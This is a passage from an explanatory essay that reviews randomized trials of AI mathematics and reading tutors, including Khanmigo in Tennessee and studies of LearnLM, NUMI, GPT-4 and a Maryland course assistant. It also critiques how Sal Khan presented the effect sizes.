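In his August blog post about the trial, Khan reported the intent-to-treat effects of about 0.06 and 0.08 SD, linked to the paper and conceded that students had used Khanmigo infrequently. But he thought these figures understated the benefit and asked readers to "anchor on" 0.14 SD instead.

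He has two good arguments for thinking the lower figures too modest. First, most of these schools already used similar software, which made the comparison demanding. It is still the comparison a district needs when choosing between remedial programmes, because it wants to know whether Khan Academy beats what it already uses. Second, the intent-to-treat effect includes students who had left the sessions and no longer used Khan Academy there. Including them pulls the effect towards zero, and the better the programme works, the more students leave.

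Khan also points out that more than a quarter of the students had a special education designation, and that people often doubt whether educational software helps this group. The trial gives him some support. Oreopoulos and Low found almost the same effect for these students as for the others, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

But Khan misdescribes how Oreopoulos and Low calculated the 0.14 SD effect. He writes that they compared the control group with only those students who remained in the sessions for all of Year 2. They actually divided the Year 2 intent-to-treat effect by the share of the year that assigned students spent in the sessions, which was about 60 per cent. Suppose a grade has 100 assigned students, of whom 60 are in the sessions at any one time. If the average gain across all 100 is 0.084 SD, and the 40 who are absent gain nothing from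 the programme, the 60 must have gained an average of 0.14 SD.

This implied effect on participants is a legitimate estimate, which Oreopoulos and Low give in their abstract, but it is the same result as the 0.084, expressed per participant. The margin of error grows in proportion, giving a range from almost zero to about 0.28 SD. The calculation assumes that students stop benefiting when they leave. If they keep some of the benefit, part of the 0.084 comes from them and the effect on participants is below 0.14, which is why Oreopoulos and Low call such figures an upper bound. In the analysis plan, the intent-to-treat effect is the primary result, and the listed analyses include rescaling by practice time but not by participation.

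Oreopoulos and Low reject the comparison Khan describes because students who did well left the sessions. If Khan Academy helps, the students it helps most are the most likely to leave, and those who remain are increasingly the ones it didn't help. Students in the comparison group also leave when they improve, but fewer would do so without the programme's help. Comparing only the students who stayed would therefore set those Khan Academy helped least against a group that kept more of its improving students.

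The researchers found signs of this. Among students still in the sessions, those with Khan Academy started the term 0.088 SD behind those without it, a gap too large to attribute to chance. In the full sample, the gap was half that size and could easily have been due to chance. When the researchers limited the comparison to students still in the sessions, over all five terms, they found an effect of 0.039 SD per term, compared with 0.040 for the full sample. So the method Khan describes does not produce a larger effect than the one he considers too conservative.

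Khan adds that the 0.14 "could have been even higher" if the students who were gaining most had stayed and kept up their pace. The trial offers no evidence for this, and one exploratory result points the other way. In Year 2, students new to the programme gained about 0.22 SD relative to students never assigned to it, while those in their second year gained about 0.09 SD. The sample was small and the second-year students were a selected group, so this difference could be noise, but it doesn't suggest that gains were accelerating when students left.

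Khan also compares the result with the 0.45 SD from India, and attributes the gap partly to the other software used by Tennessee's comparison group. But the Indian trial measured the effect of adding supervisors, as Grimaldi notes on the same blog, so the two trials measured different effects.

### The price, and Khan's reply in September

Khan's case is stronger on cost. A licence costs about $15 per student per year, and the district was already paying for the staff and the sessions. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the programme delivers far more learning per dollar than intensive human tutoring, though less per student.

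The $15 leaves out the compulsory teacher training, project manager and weekly meetings with coaches described in the registration, and the researchers acknowledge that other districts may not get the same support. It is also unknown whether the licence would be worth less without Khanmigo, because no group tried it that way.

In September, Khan told Barshay that he did not regret releasing Khanmigo before knowing whether it worked. He was confident that the early release had done "no harm", citing Khan Academy's efforts to protect student data, keep conversations safe, prevent cheating and limit false information. He said the organization had also learned from the release how to make a better version. The trial's test scores are consistent with his claim of no harm, since students with Khanmigo did no worse than students in the usual sessions. But they used it so little that their scores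 provide almost no evidence about the effects, good or bad, of heavy use. His list of safeguards also doesn't address the time and money that schools spent on an unproven product and might have spent on something else.

Khan told Barshay that he also plans to give students "credit" for using the redesigned Khanmigo, which appears automatically after a wrong answer. A second attempt with Khanmigo's help could count as one of the five correct answers they are working towards.

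This would address an obstacle. In one exchange that Oreopoulos and Low paraphrase, a student demands the solution because "I already got it wrong so theres no point doing it again". Credit would give that student a reason to go back, but it would also give students an incentive to click through a conversation without thinking. Bare answers were already the most common kind of message. If Khan Academy introduces the credit, a rise in chats will no longer be evidence that students want the tutor's help, and a rise in completed exercises may partly reflect easier marking. Measuring whether students learned more would require a test they take without the tutor.

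## What trials of other AI tutors and evidence reviews add

Students in Tennessee seldom talked to Khanmigo, so the trial there provides little evidence of how much students learn when they do talk to an AI tutor. Other researchers have tested this more directly by building the conversation into the lesson or opening the chat for the student.

### When the conversation is guaranteed

The most striking favourable result comes from a Harvard study, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). Kestin and colleagues gave physics undergraduates two lessons in random order, one in an active-learning class and one through an AI tutor built for the course. On a test straight afterwards, students had gained about twice as much from the AI lesson.

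The comparison was demanding because the tutor was tested against Kestin's own class rather than a dull lecture. But Potkalitsky, in *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?*, points out that the tutor had the correct solutions in advance, gave help one step at a time and made students attempt the work before explaining anything. The researchers also wrote the tests to match the lessons, as Bloom's students had done. Two lessons can't show whether the gains lasted, and Harvard physics students are probably more motivated than most twelve-year-olds who are behind in mathematics.

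A trial in five UK secondary schools came closer to Khanmigo's setting. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, an online mathematics platform, studied 165 students aged 13 to 15 in May and June 2025. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, Eedi gave either a pre-written hint or a text chat. The researchers randomly assigned students to hints or chats, then randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor checked every LearnLM message before the student saw it.

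On a second try at the same question, 93 per cent of students were right after help from LearnLM, 91 per cent after help from a human tutor and 65 per cent after a hint. The first question of the next unit was a harder test, on a new topic, and students got it right 66.2 per cent of the time after LearnLM, 60.7 per cent after a human tutor and 56.2 per cent after a hint. LearnLM's lead over the human tutors could be due to chance, since the plausible range is −1.4 to 12.4 points. The evidence for its ten-point lead over the hints is much stronger. Khan Academy's product tests of Khanmigo lack that comparison.

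This is good evidence that a chatbot can help schoolchildren about as well as a person typing in the same window, but human tutors supervised the chatbot. They sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages unchanged or nearly so. Pacing was their most common reason for stepping in, at 44 per cent of edits, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had lost patience. Khanmigo has no supervisor to do that. Eedi also started the chat itself and, as Oreopoulos and Low note, presented the tutor to students as human, which may have made them try harder.

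Some programmes in ordinary schools that set times for using the tutor or put an adult in charge have also produced gains. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial of Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, in eleven Ghanaian schools. Two sessions a week in school raised growth scores by about 0.36 SD, though the sessions supplemented normal teaching, so extra time on mathematics may explain part of the gain. In a World Bank after-school programme in Nigeria, teachers led the sessions and guided students' exchanges with Microsoft's Copilot. Potkalitsky reports that girls and students with higher starting scores gained most, which weakens the hope that AI tutors will help those furthest behind.

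### Practice scores and exam scores

Gains from using a chatbot can also disappear or reverse when students work alone. Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned high-school mathematics students to ordinary GPT-4, a guarded version that acted as a tutor, or no AI. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Both versions raised scores on practice problems, the guarded one by more. On a later exam without AI, students who had used ordinary GPT-4 did worse than those who had practiced without AI. The guarded version avoided this harm but produced no clear gain on the exam.

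That supports Khan Academy's decision to withhold answers, though only as a way to prevent harm. It also shows that practice scores can be a misleading measure of learning, since they rose most in a group that learned no more than students without AI. Oreopoulos and colleagues don't know why the guarded tutor failed to help. They suggest that students may have lost interest once they realized it wouldn't give them the answers, a problem that teachers who have tried Khanmigo would recognize.

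A much larger study found a similar split between homework and exams. Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026) summarizes research from Stockholm University and the University of Hong Kong that tracked 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose by 18 per cent, but within six months their monthly exam scores fell by 20 per cent. The study covers AI use in general, so its results apply more to chatbots that do students' homework than to AI tutors.

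Restricting access to an AI tutor doesn't always help. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students prepare for an exam that rewarded good results. Some had only a textbook, some could also use an AI tutor throughout, and some could use it only after reading on their own. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read first. This doesn't contradict Bastani, because the restriction was on when students could ask for help, not on whether the tutor would give answers. The reward also gave students a reason to learn the material instead of copying it.

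### Help that arrives after a mistake

Khan's redesign is based on the assumption that Khanmigo will work better if it steps in after a wrong answer, without waiting for the student to ask a question. Oreopoulos and colleagues tested a very similar approach in the same Tennessee district in March 2026. They used NUMI, a practice platform their team had built for the purpose. More than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8, at 20 schools, used NUMI for a single class period.

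About half the students got an AI tutor, which guided them through the problem step by step after their first mistake. The others saw a worked solution. Students were also randomly assigned either to get three answers in a row right before moving on or to move on more freely. The stricter rule was meant to give students a reason to listen to the tutor.

Among students under the three-in-a-row rule, the AI tutor made the next answer after a mistake 8.5 percentage points more likely to be right. But it added almost three minutes to the time students took to get back to a correct answer, and they completed about three fewer questions in the first exercise. A week later, 40.2 per cent of students with the AI tutor correctly answered a new question of the same type, compared with 37.0 per cent of those without AI. This result is only suggestive, because the p-value was 0.065 and the researchers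 chose to emphasize this question as the cleanest of several outcomes. Among students who could move on freely, the AI tutor made almost no difference to results on the later test.

The three-point gain is small, but it came from one class period. Practice without AI added only about four points on the same kind of question. If larger trials confirm the result, automatic help would add almost as much as the practice does, which would support Khan's redesign.

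Other details are less encouraging for Khan. The tutor's effect looked much bigger immediately after a mistake than a week later, and Khan Academy's next-item correctness measures only the immediate effect. Without AI, the three-in-a-row rule raised the share of students who reached three in a row by 29 percentage points but did not improve scores on the later test, so completed exercises are a poor guide to learning. NUMI also gave students no credit for being walked through a problem. A mistake reset their streak, and they had to solve the next questions to rebuild it. Khan's plan to count a second attempt made with Khanmigo's help would remove some of that pressure.

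### Whether people can get students to use the tutor

Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, tested human encouragement instead. They ran two randomized trials, with 174 and 181 elementary-school children, over 14 to 31 weeks. All the children were supposed to have time set aside for an AI reading platform. Some also worked with a person who checked in with them, encouraged them and fixed technical problems, but did not teach reading. The helpers were after-school staff in one district and middle-school students in the other.

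Without a helper, nearly half the children never used the platform, and average use was 2 minutes a week in one district and 5 in the other. The provider recommends 30 minutes a week. Helpers added about one minute a week in the first district and four in the second, and reading scores did not improve. Since every child had access to the platform and hardly any used it much, the trials can't show whether it teaches reading well.

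These trials suggest that encouragement is a weak remedy for low use. The supervisors in the Indian trial of Khan Academy added 40 minutes a week, but their job was to make sure that students practised rather than just encourage them. Robinson's helpers spent up to half of each session on check-ins and reflection, and children without helpers used the platform in only four or five weeks of the trial. The researchers don't know why, but Robinson told Meltzer (2026), in *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, that teachers may have had students do other things, which may have been just as useful.

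Use was somewhat better when teachers assigned the work. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes the rollout of Goblins, a mathematics site with an AI tutor, to 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, in 2025–26. Teachers chose the problems, and students could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher. Half the students solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who did less. Students were not randomly assigned, so motivation could account for the whole difference. Two problems a week is also very little practice, and only 6 per cent of students used Goblins for half an hour a week.

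### The Maryland trial

Jing Liu of the University of Maryland, who worked on the Goblins study, also led a trial in which an AI assistant appeared to do serious harm. Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 undergraduates in all, to add the assistant to their courses in autumn 2025 (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew its answers from the course materials. Among sections of the same course, those with the assistant had final grades 0.37 SD lower and participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, 0.90 SD lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower with the assistant, a difference that was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

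The assistant is unlikely to have caused the 0.29 SD loss. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 per cent of students with access ever used it, and that 40 per cent of those had a single session. If the loss came entirely from the users, they would have had to lose nearly 2 SD on average, about as much as Bloom reported students gaining from tutoring. University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that grades were also lower among students who had access and never used it.

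With only 15 instructors in each group, chance differences in how strictly they marked or how much online work they set seem a likelier explanation than any effect of the assistant on how they taught. The assistant also wasn't much of a tutor. Only two instructors had it set to guide students instead of answering them at the end of the term, and about three-quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions.

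Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the paper, told Palmer that the study had no clear findings (*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, 2026). The university is holding back the wider rollout. Another university trial, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning*, tested a similar course-based tutor in introductory marketing and found no significant effect on performance.

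### Why the results differ

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), examined a collection of more than 800 papers relevant to AI in schools and found only 20 with strong causal evidence. None was a high-quality study of students in American schools. The collection dates from October 2025, so it predates the results from Tennessee, NUMI and Robinson's two districts. Much of the research involved adults, other countries or experiments as short as 20 minutes. AI usually improved students' work while they had it, but results were mixed when they later had to work without it.

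Susanna Loeb worked on both the review and Robinson's trials. In September 2026, after the Tennessee results, she told LA School Report that there was still no solid research showing that AI tutoring can work at scale in the US, and that researchers' "biggest finding is that the take-up is very low."

Differences in how much students used the tutor are probably the largest reason results vary so much. At Harvard the tutor delivered the lesson, and at Eedi a wrong answer opened the chat. In Tennessee, Maryland and Robinson's districts, students could ignore the tutor and mostly did. Motivation matters because it affects use. A university student with a reward at stake will put up with questions that a bored seventh-grader won't.

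The choice of test also affects the results, as it did in Bloom's evidence. MAP covers several areas of mathematics, so a few good explanations hardly change the score. Short trials also leave no time for students to forget or for the novelty to wear off. And an AI tutor can more easily outperform a textbook or a pre-written hint than the mix of teachers and practice software that the Tennessee comparison group had.

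Some gains from "AI tutors" come from the choice of exercises rather than from conversation. The Hechinger Report describes a trial in a five-month after-school Python course, in which students did better on the final exam when software matched problems to their level than when they followed a fixed order. Khan Academy's practice platform already matched exercises to students without Khanmigo. Angel Chung, who invented the tutor in the trial, converted the gain into 6 to 9 months of extra schooling but conceded that this was "not a perfect estimate."

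Several of the models in these trials are now out of date. Bastani tested GPT-4 and the Maryland trial used GPT-4o, and Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its Gemini models. Accuracy may not improve much, because supervisors in the UK trial found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages. Newer models could still be better at noticing when a student has had enough questions. Oreopoulos and colleagues expect a more capable tutor to give the same help in less time, which would let students get through more of the lesson.
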